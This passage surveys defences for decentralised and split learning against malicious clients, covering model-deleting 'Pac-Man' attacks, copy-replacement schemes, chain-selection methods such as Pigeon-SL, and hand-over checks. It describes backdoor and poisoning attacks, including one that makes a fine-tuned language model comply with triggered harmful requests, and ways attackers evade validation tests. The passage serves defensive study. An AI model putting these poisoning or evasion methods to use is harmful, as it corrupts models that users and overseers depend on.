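SENTINEL detected the attacks that would have destroyed the model, many of them within about seven steps, but missed every attack that reversed the signs of gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks subtle enough to escape detection can do only limited harm, and they prove a version of this for a fixed detection threshold. Still, a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 isn't trivial, since it corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 46 to 54.

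In a harder test, three of the eight workers in each stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. SENTINEL detected 92 per cent of them, and the final loss was 3.83. About one in six of the workers it flagged was honest. Results varied more with larger models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the system missed all the workers that added random noise to their activations, though the loss barely changed. At 4 billion parameters, it detected 69 per cent of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

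The paper estimates that SENTINEL trains twice as fast as a system that duplicates all the work, at 12,966 tokens per second compared with 6,483. The second figure is exactly half the first, so it appears to have been calculated rather than measured. Duplication would catch every attacker in the comparison, while SENTINEL caught 87 per cent, so the choice depends on whether the group can tolerate some undetected tampering.

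SENTINEL's tests cover attacks that disrupt training, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the remaining threats. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that a participant holding only one middle stage can plant a backdoor during a language model's fine-tuning. They split a 1-billion-parameter model into four stages and gave the attacker the second. The validation loss stayed close to normal, but the finished model complied with 94 per cent of harmful requests that included the trigger. A model fine-tuned without the attack complied with about 20 per cent of harmful requests. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked more than 60 per cent of the time.

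## Random routes and clients that destroy the model they receive

Random-walk training, in which each client trains the model and passes it to a randomly chosen neighbour, works even if nobody knows the layout of the whole network and the clients can't agree on a chain or a ring. *Stochastic Gradient Descent under Markovian Sampling Schemes* (Even, 2023) contrasts this with gossip methods, in which neighbours repeatedly average their models. Every message in random-walk training carries the training forward, while gossip uses messages to bring the clients' separate models into agreement.

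The simplest rule is to pick every neighbour with equal probability. A client with ten neighbours then receives the model five times as often as a client with two, so its data have five times the influence. The Metropolis–Hastings rule, which Chen and colleagues use, removes this bias. A client with $d_u$ neighbours draws one of them at random and sends the model there with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{d_u}{d_v}\right)$$

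where $d_v$ is the number of neighbours that the chosen client has. Otherwise it keeps the model for another step. When a client with two neighbours draws a client with ten, it therefore sends the model only one time in five. In the long run, every client trains the model equally often.

### A client that deletes models

A random route eventually takes the model to every client, including a Pac-Man client, which deletes each arriving model with probability $\zeta$ and otherwise trains it and passes it on. The Pac-Man client may choose a $\zeta$ below 1 because its neighbours might notice if it never sent them a model.

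*Self-Creating Random Walks for Decentralized Learning under Pac-Man Attacks* (Chen, Parag and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a black-hole attack, in which a computer on a network silently drops the data packets it should forward. Someone at a packet's destination may notice that it is missing, but a travelling model has no destination, so no particular client is waiting for it.

Suppose 100 clients can all reach one another and one of them deletes every model it receives. The model reaches this client with a probability of about 1/100 at each step, so it survives $t$ steps with probability $0.99^t$. That probability falls to one half after about 69 steps, and the average lifetime is 100 steps. With $N$ clients and an attacker that deletes each model it receives with probability $\zeta$, the average lifetime is $N/\zeta$ steps. Even if the attacker in this example deletes only one arrival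 in ten, the model lasts about 1,000 steps on average.

Starting with several copies helps less than one might expect. While ten copies are circulating, the next loss comes after about 10 steps on average. With nine copies it takes about 11 steps, and the last copy lasts 100. If the copies move independently, the average time until all ten are gone is about

$$100\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1{10}\right)\approx 293\ \text{steps}$$

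Ten times as many copies thus last less than three times as long, and even 1,000 copies would last only about 750 steps. Any fixed number of copies is eventually lost, however small $\zeta$ is. To keep training, the clients must replace lost copies while they still have one to duplicate.

### Estimating how many copies are left

No client can see how many copies remain. One simple rule replaces any copy that a client hasn't seen for a fixed time, but several clients may then replace the same missing copy. In *Self-Regulating Random Walks for Resilient Decentralized Learning on Graphs*, Egger, Bitar and colleagues (2024) found that this rule produced far too many copies and proposed a method called DecAFork instead.

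In DecAFork, each client records when every copy last visited it and learns from past visits how long copies usually take to return. When a copy arrives at time $t$, the client calculates

$$\hat\theta=\frac12+\sum_{\ell} S(t-L_\ell)$$

The sum covers the other copies that the client knows, and $L_\ell$ is the time of copy $\ell$'s last visit. $S$ is the probability that a surviving copy would stay away longer than this one has, so a copy's term falls from nearly 1 just after a visit to nearly 0 after a long absence. Surviving copies add one half on average, so $\hat\theta$ is about 5 when ten copies are alive. If $\hat\theta$ falls below a threshold $\varepsilon$, the client duplicates the visiting copy with a probability of one over the target number of copies, here 1/10. If duplication were certain, all the clients holding copies might duplicate them at once.

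A higher threshold makes the clients respond to losses faster but also make more unnecessary duplicates. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, with a threshold of 2 and ten surviving copies, the clients make an unnecessary duplicate about once every 9,400 steps. If five copies are lost, they make a new one about every ten steps once the lost copies have faded from the estimates. With a threshold of 3.25, they make an unnecessary duplicate about every 48 steps even when all ten copies survive.

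Egger and colleagues' simulations show the same conflict. They used 100 clients with eight neighbours each and a target of ten copies. With a threshold of 2, the number of copies recovered after several failed at once, but not when a malicious client kept deleting every copy it received. With a threshold of 3.25, the copies survived the malicious client, but their number grew well beyond ten when that client stopped deleting them. An extended version, DecAFork+, also lets clients delete visiting copies when they estimate that there are too many. It handled both situations, but the number of copies fluctuated more, and each deletion discards any training that only the deleted copy had received.

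DecAFork also needs an initial period in which no copies are lost, long enough for every copy to visit every client. This is a serious weakness if the attacker is active from the beginning. In a network where all 100 clients can reach one another, a copy has a 1 in 99 chance of visiting every honest client before it reaches the attacker.

### Average Crossing

Average Crossing, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, does without the estimate. Each client remembers only when it last had a visit from any copy, and follows these steps:

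1. When a copy arrives, the client calculates the time since the previous visit.
2. If the gap is longer than a threshold $A$, the client duplicates the arriving model with probability $q$. If several copies arrive together, it picks one of them at random.
3. The client sends the original and any duplicate on their way independently, and restarts its clock.

The gap between visits is informative because it grows as copies disappear. In a fully connected network of 100 clients, a copy visits a given client about every ten steps when there are ten copies, and about every 50 steps when there are two.

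We can roughly estimate how many copies a threshold of $A$ steps maintains. Suppose there are $z$ copies, the attacker deletes every copy it receives, and $q=1$. The attacker then deletes about $z/100$ copies per step. Each arriving copy has probability $0.99^{zA}$ of reaching a client that has waited longer than $A$, so the clients make about $z\times0.99^{zA}$ duplicates per step. Losses and duplicates balance when $zA$ is about 458. A threshold of 46 steps would therefore maintain about ten copies, and a threshold of 92 about five. A threshold near 458 would maintain only one, which the attacker would soon delete.

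Chen and colleagues prove that the population can't grow without limit, whatever the threshold. Each honest client makes at most one duplicate per step, but the number of deletions rises with the number of copies. In the example, the clients can add at most 99 copies per step, so the population shrinks on average once it exceeds 9,900. This limit is far above the populations that sensible thresholds produce.

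Their result on extinction is narrower. It covers a simplified version of the algorithm on an almost fully connected network, in which each copy looks only at the time since its own last visit to a client. For this version, extinction is certain when

$$A\ \ge\ 1+\frac{\ln\dfrac{N-2}{(N-1)N}}{\ln\dfrac{N-2}{N-1}}$$

which for 100 clients means a threshold of 456 steps or more. The proof shows that long-term survival is possible only for thresholds of 0 and 1, and leaves everything in between open. The simplified version also ignores how many other copies there are, so its population can grow indefinitely, which is how it can survive for ever.

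Average Crossing itself can't guarantee that the model survives forever. As long as the number of copies stays below some limit, there is always a small chance that they all move to the attacker in the same step, so eventually they will all be destroyed. With ten copies in the fully connected network, that chance is 1 in $10^{20}$ per step, and the copies are more likely to die out gradually. In practice, they only need to last until training ends. In simulations of 50,000 steps with 100 clients, extinction was rare at low thresholds and certain above a critical value that depended on the network.

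### Why the survivors learn something slightly different

A duplicate starts with the weights of the model it copies, so a line of copies, each made from the one before, learns like a single model that the attacker never deleted. Chen and colleagues prove that such a line converges if every client's loss is strongly convex and removing the attacker doesn't split the network. The result applies only to runs in which some copy survives.

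The line doesn't converge to the model that the group wanted. Instead of minimising the average of all the clients' losses, it minimises

$$\sum_u \nu_u f_u(x)$$

where $f_u$ is client $u$'s loss and $\nu_u$ is the share of its steps that a long-surviving copy spends at that client. If the attacker deletes every arrival, no surviving copy has ever trained on its data. Suppose that the data of 99 honest clients favour a value of 0 for some weight and the attacker's data favour 10, with equal curvature. The best shared value is 0.1, but the survivors converge to 0. That difference is small, but if the attacker is the only hospital with patients who have a rare condition, the survivors never learn to recognise it.

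On a ring, where the model moves left or right at random, the surviving copies also rarely visit the attacker's neighbours, because a copy that goes there is likely to meet the attacker soon. According to the formula, the client opposite the attacker gets about 1.6 per cent of the steps and each of the attacker's two neighbours gets about 0.05 per cent, compared with 1 per cent each under an even division. Chen and colleagues describe visits on the ring as uniform across the honest clients, which doesn't follow from their formula. The true imbalance may be smaller than the formula implies, because Average Crossing makes duplicates where visits are rare and the proof doesn't account for this.

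In an artificial regression task, the final model was 0.051 from the true optimum on the ring and 0.019 from it in the fully connected network, which fits this explanation. The next experiment used handwritten digits, divided unevenly among 100 clients, with an attacker that deleted every model it received. The figures for this experiment are accuracy percentages.

| Network | One copy, no attacker | Average Crossing | DecAFork | One copy, never replaced |
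|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 97.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 55.1 |
| Eight neighbours each | 97.2 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 51.7 |
| Ring | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 55.4 |
| Random links | 97.5 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 58.1 |

Replacing lost copies rescued the training. The two methods did equally well because they differ only in when they duplicate a model. The remaining gap of one to two points probably came from the missing data, since it almost disappeared when every client had a similar mix of digits. With that mix, for example, Average Crossing reached 97.6 per cent on the ring, compared with 97.4 without an attacker. The ring did no worse than the other networks on this task, perhaps because the clients near the attacker had few examples that the others lacked.

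### Restarting after the last copy is gone

DecAFork and Average Crossing can duplicate a model only when one arrives, so they can't recover once every copy is gone. Create-If-Late, the method in Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper, can recover because each client keeps a copy of the last model that visited it, so the number of travelling models may reach zero but never permanently. If more than $A$ steps pass without a visit, the client creates a new travelling model from its saved copy with probability $q$, and tries again at each later step if it fails.

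The new model starts from the weights the saved model had when it left the client, at least $A$ steps earlier, so it lacks the training that model later received from other clients. After a complete extinction, the client that has gone longest without a visit reaches the threshold first, so the first restart uses the oldest saved copy. A duplicate made by DecAFork or Average Crossing, by contrast, includes all of the visiting model's training.

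In a fully connected network, the paper shows that the long-run share of steps in which some model is training is at least

$$\frac{N/\zeta}{N/\zeta+A-1+1/q}$$

With 100 clients and $\zeta=q=1$, this is 91 per cent for a threshold of 10 and 22 per cent for a threshold of 350. It counts all training, including steps whose results are lost when the next model starts from an older copy, so the useful share can be lower.

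A short threshold reduces idle time but creates more copies of the model and more messages. The paper proves that the expected number of copies in a fully connected network is at most $qN^2/\zeta$, unless the group starts with more. For 100 clients, the shortest threshold and $q=1$, this bound is 10,000 copies, but simulations peaked at about 205. Lowering $q$ to 1/100 reduced the peak to about 45. With a threshold of 55, about ten copies circulated, so the clients sent about ten messages per step. Gossip among the same clients would need 9,900 messages per step, and its loss fell much more slowly for the same number of messages.

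With a threshold of 350, the population of models recovered after dying out, even when ten of the 100 clients were attackers. The loss curves stayed flat while no model existed, then started falling again. When DecAFork was badly tuned, its models died out permanently in the same kind of test.

Copies of the model meet the attacker less often on the ring, so Chen and colleagues started the learning tests there with one copy instead of ten to make the attack more visible. A copy that starts opposite the attacker and moves at every step survives for 2,500 steps on average, compared with 100 in the fully connected network. On unevenly divided digits, Create-If-Late reached 96.8 per cent accuracy on the ring with a short threshold and 96.1 per cent with a long one. Training without an attacker reached 97.3 per cent.

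This method also leaves the optimum shifted. A group could in principle correct the shift by giving more weight to updates from neglected clients, but it would need to know where the attacker is and how models move through the whole network. Chen and colleagues warn that estimating these from local observations could amplify malicious updates, and they leave the problem open.

### When the attacker changes the model instead

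All these methods track when models arrive, not what they contain. A malicious client that alters every model and sends it on doesn't change the visiting times, so it triggers no replacement. The earlier arithmetic also applies to this attack, so in the network of 100 clients, half of the ten copies pass through the attacker within about 69 steps, and all ten have done so after about 293 steps on average.

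Honest clients take about 100 training steps between the model's visits to the attacker. At a learning rate of 0.1, these steps remove practically all of an error in a direction with a curvature of 1, but leave 90 per cent of an error where the curvature is 0.01. A backdoor that doesn't affect the honest clients' losses can therefore persist between visits, as it did in Nuding's chains.

Duplication can also increase the share of contaminated models. Suppose one of ten copies is altered and a burst of failures leaves only that copy and one clean one. Once the clients have restored the population to ten, about half of the copies will carry the alteration. Create-If-Late adds another risk, because a client's saved copy may predate the honest training that repaired an error. The copy may also predate the attack, but the client cannot tell which is the case and restores it either way.

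Contamination could spread even faster if travelling models exchange information. In *Multi-Token Random-Walk Learning via Meeting-Triggered Information Exchange*, Yeh and Chen (2026) let models that meet at a client average either their weights or their gradients. They treat all models equally because the clients don't know how reliable each model is. Averaging weights gave better results across all the models, but a good model could lose its advantage by meeting a worse one.

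The paper doesn't study attackers, but the effect of a weight error can be calculated. If a model with an error $e$ meets a clean one, averaging their weights leaves both with an error of $e/2$. In the main experiment, with 50 models and 100 clients, a model meets at least one other in about two steps out of five, so a single altered model could affect most of the others within a few dozen steps. Averaging gradients instead keeps the models separate, so an altered model influences the others only through its gradients.

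Most research on attackers that corrupt the contents of circulating models comes from work on gossip methods. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that when neighbours average their models, one malicious client's false values eventually reach every client, including those with no direct link to it. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (2024) examines networks in which clients circulate pieces of models. Honest clients could pass on the malicious pieces they received, speeding up their spread. Dividing the models into very many pieces made honest clients more resilient when malicious clients were placed at random. In networks with hubs, a different placement of the malicious clients reduced accuracy drastically compared with random placement.

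These results don't transfer directly, because a client in random-walk training, like one in a chain, may see only one model. Chen and colleagues leave attacks that combine deletion with other malicious behaviour to future work.

Another approach is to keep the route short. *Fully-Distributed Construction of Byzantine-Resilient Dynamic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) uses random walks to pick honest clients in a network with many malicious ones. The length of each walk is proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, and most walks that start in a well-connected honest core never leave it. Walks this short are enough for choosing clients, but training usually takes many more steps. With one attacker among 100 clients, a walk of 15 steps avoids the attacker 86 per cent of the time, while a walk of 1,000 steps avoids it about once in 23,000 attempts.

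## Training several chains in parallel and discarding the worse ones

A short chain often avoids malicious clients, but a group that trains only one chain can't tell whether it has avoided them. If the clients instead form several short chains that all start from the same model, the group can test the resulting models and keep the best one. *Pigeon-SL* (Park, Quek and Seo, 2025) develops this idea for split learning, a kind of sequential training in which no client holds the whole model.

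### Split learning

In split learning, each client holds only the first few layers of the model, and a server holds the rest. Phones and other small devices can then help to train a model that is too large for them. Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSplit*, divided an image classifier so that each client held fewer than 15,000 of its 11.2 million weights. Their clients also held the last layers, which let them keep their labels private. In Park and colleagues' version, clients send their labels to the server, and one training step goes like this:

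1. The client runs a batch of examples through its layers and sends the resulting activations to the server, along with the correct labels.
2. The server runs the activations through its own layers, calculates the loss and updates those layers.
3. The server sends back the gradient for the activations.
4. The client uses this gradient to update its own layers.

After an agreed number of batches, the client passes its layers' weights to the next client. The server keeps its own layers and continues training them with the new client. In split federated learning, the clients instead train at the same time and average their layers.

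Park and colleagues consider three attacks on this procedure. A malicious client can send false labels, send false activations, or alter the gradient it receives before updating its layers. A model with one weight on each side illustrates the effects. The client multiplies its input by its weight, 2, and the server multiplies the client's output by its weight, 3. For an input of 1, the model outputs 6, but the correct output is 5. The loss is half the squared error.

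| Client's behaviour | Gradient for the server's weight | Gradient for the client's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 3 |
| Gives the correct output as 8 | −4 | −6 |
| Sends an activation of −2 instead of 2 | 22 | −33 |
| Reverses the gradient it receives | 2 | −3 |

The false label pushes both weights in the wrong direction. The false activation makes the server's gradient 11 times too large and corrupts the gradient that returns to the client. Reversing the gradient damages only the client's weight at first. With a learning rate of 0.1, an honest step brings the output to 4.76, while the attacker's step brings it to 6.44. From the next batch on, however, the server fits its layers to activations from a damaged client side.

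The next client inherits both kinds of damage, because it receives the client-side weights and trains with the same server. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes backdoors that persist over several rounds in the same way. Rieger and colleagues point out that if the group discovers a poisoned model only at the end of a round, it has to discard the work of every client that trained after the attacker. Separate chains limit that loss, because clients in one chain don't build on the work of another during the same round.

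### N + 1 chains for N malicious clients

Before training, the server in Pigeon-SL collects a set of labelled validation examples and sends a copy to every client. The group also has to choose $N$, the largest number of malicious clients it wants to tolerate. Each round then has five steps:

1. The server divides the clients at random into $N+1$ chains of equal length, with no client in more than one chain.
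2. Every chain starts from the same weights and trains by ordinary split learning. The server keeps a separate copy of its layers for each chain.
3. The last client in each chain runs the validation examples through its layers and sends the activations to the server, which calculates the chain's validation loss.
4. The server keeps the chain with the lowest loss and discards the others.
5. The last client of the chosen chain sends its weights to the first client of every chain in the next round.

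Discarding a whole chain in this way is called branch pruning. The server doesn't try to identify malicious clients, and clients in a discarded chain take part again in the next round.

The scheme is named after the pigeonhole principle, which guarantees that at least one chain is honest. No client belongs to two chains, so if every chain contained a malicious client, there would be at least $N+1$ malicious clients. There are at most $N$, so at least one chain has none.

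With 12 clients and $N=3$, the server forms four chains of three. If three clients are malicious, random assignment puts them in three different chains in 49 per cent of rounds, leaving exactly one honest chain. Two chains are honest in another 49 per cent of rounds, and three in the remaining 2 per cent. At least one honest chain is guaranteed only if $N$ is no smaller than the number of malicious clients. With a fourth malicious client, all four chains contain one in about 16 per cent of rounds, and this will probably happen at least once in ten rounds.

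Nine of the 12 client turns in each round go to waste, because the model that survives has trained with only three clients. An enhanced version, Pigeon-SL+, makes up for this by training the chosen chain three more times before the next round. Its model then gets 12 turns of training, as in an ordinary chain, but the clients perform 21 turns in total: 12 to select a chain and nine to continue training it. For $M$ clients in $R$ chains, the total is

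$$2M-\frac{M}{R}$$

The table shows how the cost for 12 clients depends on the number of malicious clients tolerated.

| Malicious clients tolerated | Chains | Clients in each | Turns discarded per round | Total turns, Pigeon-SL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 22 |
| 11 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 23 |

In the last row, the surviving model learns from only one client per round, so little collaboration remains. Testing the chains also adds computation. With 5,000 training examples per client and 3,000 validation examples, the paper's formula implies that the clients process 129,000 examples per round in Pigeon-SL+ with four chains, compared with 60,000 in an ordinary chain. The round need not take longer if the server can train four chains at once, because choosing a chain then takes the time of three turns and the extra training takes nine, which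 adds up to the same 12 turns as an ordinary chain.

The extra training also gives an attacker an opening. Park and colleagues describe no second comparison after it, so a malicious client could train honestly until the server has chosen its chain, then attack during the three further passes.

### Checking the final hand-over

The server doesn't have the client-side layers, so it can't test a chain without help from the last client. If that client is malicious, it could send the activations of a well-trained model, get its chain selected, and then hand over different weights.

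To prevent this, before training starts, the first client in each of the next round's chains runs the validation examples through the weights it received and sends the activations to the server. There are $N+1$ of these clients, so at least one is honest. If the new activations differ from those used to select the chain, the server discards that chain, goes back to the previous round's results and picks another. The server and the other chains' last clients must therefore keep their weights until the check is complete.

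Although a single honest client can expose a false hand-over, a malicious client can also raise a false alarm by sending wrong activations that make an honest predecessor look malicious. Park and colleagues don't explain how the server would tell whose activations are wrong. In the example with three malicious clients out of 12, at least one of the four first clients is malicious in 75 per cent of rounds. Signatures could settle such disputes. Clients in Rieger and colleagues' system sign the models they pass on, so a server could require an accuser to produce the signed weights. But the server would then see the client-side layers, which split learning normally keeps from it.

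The check also confirms only that the weights handed over behave like the ones the server tested, at least on the validation examples. A client that planted a backdoor before the test and handed over the same weights would pass.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Park and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with small networks.

| | Digits | Photographs |
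|---|---|---|
| Clients | 12 | 20 |
| Training images per client | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Shared validation images | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Malicious clients | 1, 3 or 5 | 1, 4 or 9 |
| Chains | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 5 or 10 |

In the first attack, malicious clients shifted every label by three, so a 2 became a 5. In the second, they replaced 90 per cent of each activation with random noise. In the third, they reversed the gradients they received. The baselines were an ordinary chain and a version of split federated learning that used the same grouping and selection.

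The paper gives the results only as curves, so this comparison is qualitative. With three malicious clients, the ordinary chain's accuracy on the digits fluctuated widely under false labels and reversed gradients, while the methods that selected among groups trained steadily. The two Pigeon versions learned faster than split federated learning and ended with higher accuracy. False activations did less harm on this task. The ordinary chain still learned quickly, though Pigeon-SL+ eventually overtook it.

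The clearest result came from the photographs, where the ordinary chain failed to learn at all with four malicious clients sending false activations, while both Pigeon versions trained successfully. Extra training can't explain Pigeon-SL's success, because it uses no more training turns than the ordinary chain. In tests with different numbers of malicious clients, Pigeon-SL+ generally did better than the ordinary chain, but it became slower and less accurate as the number of malicious clients rose.

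The curves don't include a group without malicious clients, so they don't show how much accuracy an honest group would lose by using the method. All clients also had data from the same distribution, which makes validation loss a much fairer test than it would be among hospitals. The server might discard the chain containing a hospital with unusual patients round after round, along with anything the model had learned about those patients.

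### Why the honest chain may lose

The pigeonhole argument proves that at least one chain has no malicious clients, but the server keeps the chain with the lowest loss, which may be a different one. Park and colleagues accept this, arguing that if a chain with a malicious client has the lowest loss, its honest clients must have outweighed the attack. That is reasonable for the three attacks they tested, which all damage the model's general performance, but it doesn't hold for a backdoor, which may barely affect the loss on ordinary examples.

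*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) measured backdoor success and clean accuracy in split learning. In one of six network designs, the backdoor worked on 99.98 per cent of triggered images, and clean accuracy was 69.55 per cent, the same as without an attack. In the other five, the attack lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 to 15 points, so a validation test would have had a good chance of detecting it. But the malicious clients poisoned three-quarters of their data, and a more careful attacker could poison less.

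If backdoored chains score as well as honest ones, the server is in effect choosing a chain at random. With 12 clients split into four chains and three of the clients malicious, it would keep a chain containing a malicious client in 62 per cent of rounds. The chance of it avoiding such chains for ten rounds in a row is less than 1 in 10,000. With only one malicious client, it would keep that client's chain in one round out of four.

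Choosing the surviving chain at random wouldn't reduce the attacker's share of the training. In an ordinary chain, one malicious client among 12 performs one-twelfth of the turns. If Pigeon-SL splits the 12 clients into four chains of three, the malicious client's chain survives a quarter of the time, and the client performs a third of the turns in that chain, so its average share is still one-twelfth. Discarding chains protects the model only to the extent that the validation test can distinguish good chains from bad ones.

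Once a backdoored chain is selected, every chain in the next round starts from its model. By the pigeonhole argument, at least one chain in that round still has no malicious clients, but it too starts from the backdoored model.

A malicious client can also improve its chain's odds of being selected by training on the validation examples, since every client has a copy of them and their labels. This can give its chain a lower validation loss than any honest chain. The hand-over check wouldn't reveal the training, because the client does hand over the selected model.

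### What the convergence proof assumes

Park and colleagues also prove that Pigeon-SL converges, in the sense that the average squared gradient shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. One term in the bound grows with the number of chains, which reflects the training that the method discards. The central step compares the selected chain with an honest one:

$$\mathbb E[L(\theta_{\text{selected}})]=\mathbb E[\bar\ell_{\text{selected}}]\ \le\ \mathbb E[\bar\ell_{\text{honest}}]=\mathbb E[L(\theta_{\text{honest}})]$$

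Here $L$ is the true loss, $\bar\ell$ is the validation loss, and $\theta$ is the model at the end of a chain. The inequality holds because the server picks the model with the lowest validation loss. The rest of the proof shows how much progress an honest chain makes, under the standard assumptions that losses are smooth and gradients are correct on average.

The proof does not model what malicious clients do. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because if every step above were valid, the selected model would be expected to do at least as well as the honest one under any attack.

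The first equality is the weak step, because validation loss is an unbiased estimate of true loss only if the model doesn't depend on the validation examples. The selected model does depend on them, because the server chose it for its low loss on those examples, and a malicious client may also have trained on them. Suppose an honest chain has a loss of 0.4 on both the validation examples and new ones, while a malicious chain that has memorised the validation examples has a loss of 0.1 on them and 2.0 on new ones. The server picks the malicious chain, and the true loss is five times the proof's upper bound.

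The paper's lemma for this step defines $L$ as the average loss on the validation examples, which makes the equality true by definition. Elsewhere in the paper, $L$ is the loss on the clients' own data. The theorem is therefore sound only if the two losses are interchangeable, and attackers with access to the validation set can prevent that.

Fresh validation examples would narrow this gap. The server could withhold them until the last client in each chain had published a hash of its weights, so that nobody could train on them first. Even then, the theorem would cover only the loss on ordinary examples, not backdoors.

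### A similar selection tested against backdoors

Park and colleagues didn't test backdoors, but García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2026) tested them on a closely related scheme in *Resilient Federated Chain*. The "chain" in the title is a blockchain, a shared record that participants can't easily alter. The scheme divides clients into separate pools, and each pool averages its clients' models instead of having the clients train in sequence. The pool whose model scores best on a public validation set adds that model to the blockchain, and all the pools start the next round from it.

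An earlier scheme, Proof of Federated Learning, uses plain averaging within each pool and selects among the pools' models by accuracy. Resilient Federated Chain lets the group choose a different validation measure and a more robust way of combining models, such as Krum. The experiments ran for 100 rounds with 75 clients per round. Malicious clients either flipped labels or planted a backdoor triggered by a white box in the corner of the image. They could also enlarge their updates to replace the pool's model.

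The table shows average percentages over the last ten rounds, with selection by validation loss. "Backdoor score" is the accuracy the paper reports on the attacker's task, so lower is better.

| Measure and images | No pools, plain averaging | Plain pools, one attacked | Plain pools, all attacked | Krum in each pool, all attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy under label flipping, digits | 11 | 99 | 91 | 97 |
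| Clean accuracy under label flipping, clothing | 51 | 91 | 82 | 88 |
| Clean accuracy under label flipping, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 96 | 20 | 84 |
| Backdoor score, digits | 97 | 80 | 98 | 78 |
| Backdoor score, clothing | 91 | 77 | 91 | 71 |
| Backdoor score, CIFAR-10 | 75 | 72 | 84 | 59 |

Selection worked very well against label flipping as long as some pools were clean. When every pool contained a malicious client, the server had no clean model to select, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 collapsed. Pigeon-SL would have the same problem if there were more than $N$ malicious clients.

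The backdoor results are much less clear. García-Márquez and colleagues conclude that selection stopped the backdoor when only one pool was attacked, even though the backdoor score stayed between 72 and 80 per cent on these three datasets. They cite the high loss on the backdoor task, which they interpret as correct predictions made with low confidence, and suggest that a confidence threshold could filter out those predictions.

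That explanation doesn't fit the numbers if the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers. With ten classes, the predicted class has a probability of at least 10 per cent, so a correct prediction has a loss of at most about 2.3. On the digits, the average backdoor loss was 5.26 and the score was 80 per cent. The other 20 per cent of images must therefore have had an average loss of at least 17, which means the model gave the attacker's label almost no probability on them. Those images account for the high average loss, so it doesn't show that the backdoor failed on the rest.

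The backdoor may still have been weaker than a score of 80 per cent suggests. Every defence tested on the digits with one pool attacked had a backdoor score between 75 and 80 per cent, which would be surprising if they had all let the backdoor through to the same extent. Some test images might count as successes for another reason. The paper gives no backdoor score for an unattacked model, so the actual effect is unknown. The comparison between columns is more informative. On the digits, selection with at least one clean pool lowered the score from 97 to 80 per cent, but gave no such benefit when all the pools were attacked.

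Selection could help here because the backdoor also harmed performance on the main task. García-Márquez and colleagues suggest that a pool learning both tasks made less progress on the main one and so was often not selected. An attacker in one of Pigeon-SL's chains would probably be harder to catch, because honest clients later in the chain can repair the damage to main-task performance before the validation test.

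Krum did better when every pool was attacked, although the experiments were designed so that at least one pool had few enough malicious clients for Krum to work. But without any attack, pools using Krum reached only 84 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96 per cent for plain averaging.

A server with access to all the weights could also use Krum to compare the final models of several chains, but it would need many more chains than Pigeon-SL. Krum needs at least nine chains to tolerate three contaminated ones, so with 12 clients most chains would consist of a single client. Pigeon-SL needs only four because it uses a validation test to recognise the good chain, even if the other three are contaminated.

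## Checking, rolling back and replacing checkpoints

Pigeon-SL keeps the previous round's results until it has checked the hand-over, so it can go back one round. If the group discovers contamination later, it needs a checkpoint from before the damage. It also needs a way to detect the damage, and the earliest opportunity is at the hand-over.

### What a client can check at hand-over

The check that needs the least computation uses a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. Client 3 publishes the hash of the weights it is handing over, and Client 4 calculates the hash of the file that arrives. If the two match, the file did not change on the way. Client 3 has to sign the hash or send it separately, because anyone able to swap the file could otherwise swap the hash too.

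A matching hash does not show how Client 3 trained, since a file of poisoned weights also has a valid hash. *RingFFL* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combines hash checks with financial penalties. Clients in a ring pay deposits in digital currency before training, and a blockchain records the payments. A client that drops out forfeits its deposit to the others, and clients get their money only if the hashes of their model parameters are verified. The hash check guarantees only that a client sent the parameters it had committed to, although the paper describes it as guaranteeing that the transmitted parameters are correct. The check helps to settle disputes and the deposits discourage clients from quitting early, but a client can still plant a backdoor and collect its deposit.

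The deposits can also hurt honest clients. One of the paper's peer reviewers asked what would happen to clients that couldn't pay or that dropped out for technical reasons. Another asked why tests with five clients were enough.

Client 4 can also measure the validation loss of the arriving model. If the loss is high, the model may be damaged or Client 4's patients may be unusual. Testing checkpoints 2 and 3 on the same photographs is more informative because it shows what Client 3's turn changed. Using the same photographs also reduces noise. Suppose each model classifies about 93 per cent of 1,000 photographs correctly and they disagree on 40. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 if each model is tested on a different set. The comparison still misses a backdoor that doesn't affect results on ordinary photographs, and the loss of any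 skill that Client 4's photographs don't test.

A group without suitable test data might be able to make some. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a method for parallel training in which the server records the shared model over the first rounds, generates artificial examples from that record, and uses them to identify malicious clients. A chain that keeps its checkpoints has a similar record, but an attacker that trains during those first rounds would also affect the record.

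### Measuring the change in the weights

With checkpoints 2 and 3, Client 4 can also measure how far Client 3 moved the weights and in which direction. This exposes crude attacks, such as adding large random noise. A careful attacker can hide a harmful change inside a normal one. Suppose honest training moves the weights by a distance of 1, and the attacker adds a change of 0.3 at right angles to it. The total distance is

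$$\sqrt{1^2+0.3^2}\approx 1.04$$

so the update is only 4 per cent longer than an honest one, and its direction differs by about 17 degrees. Two honest hospitals with different patients could easily differ by more than that.

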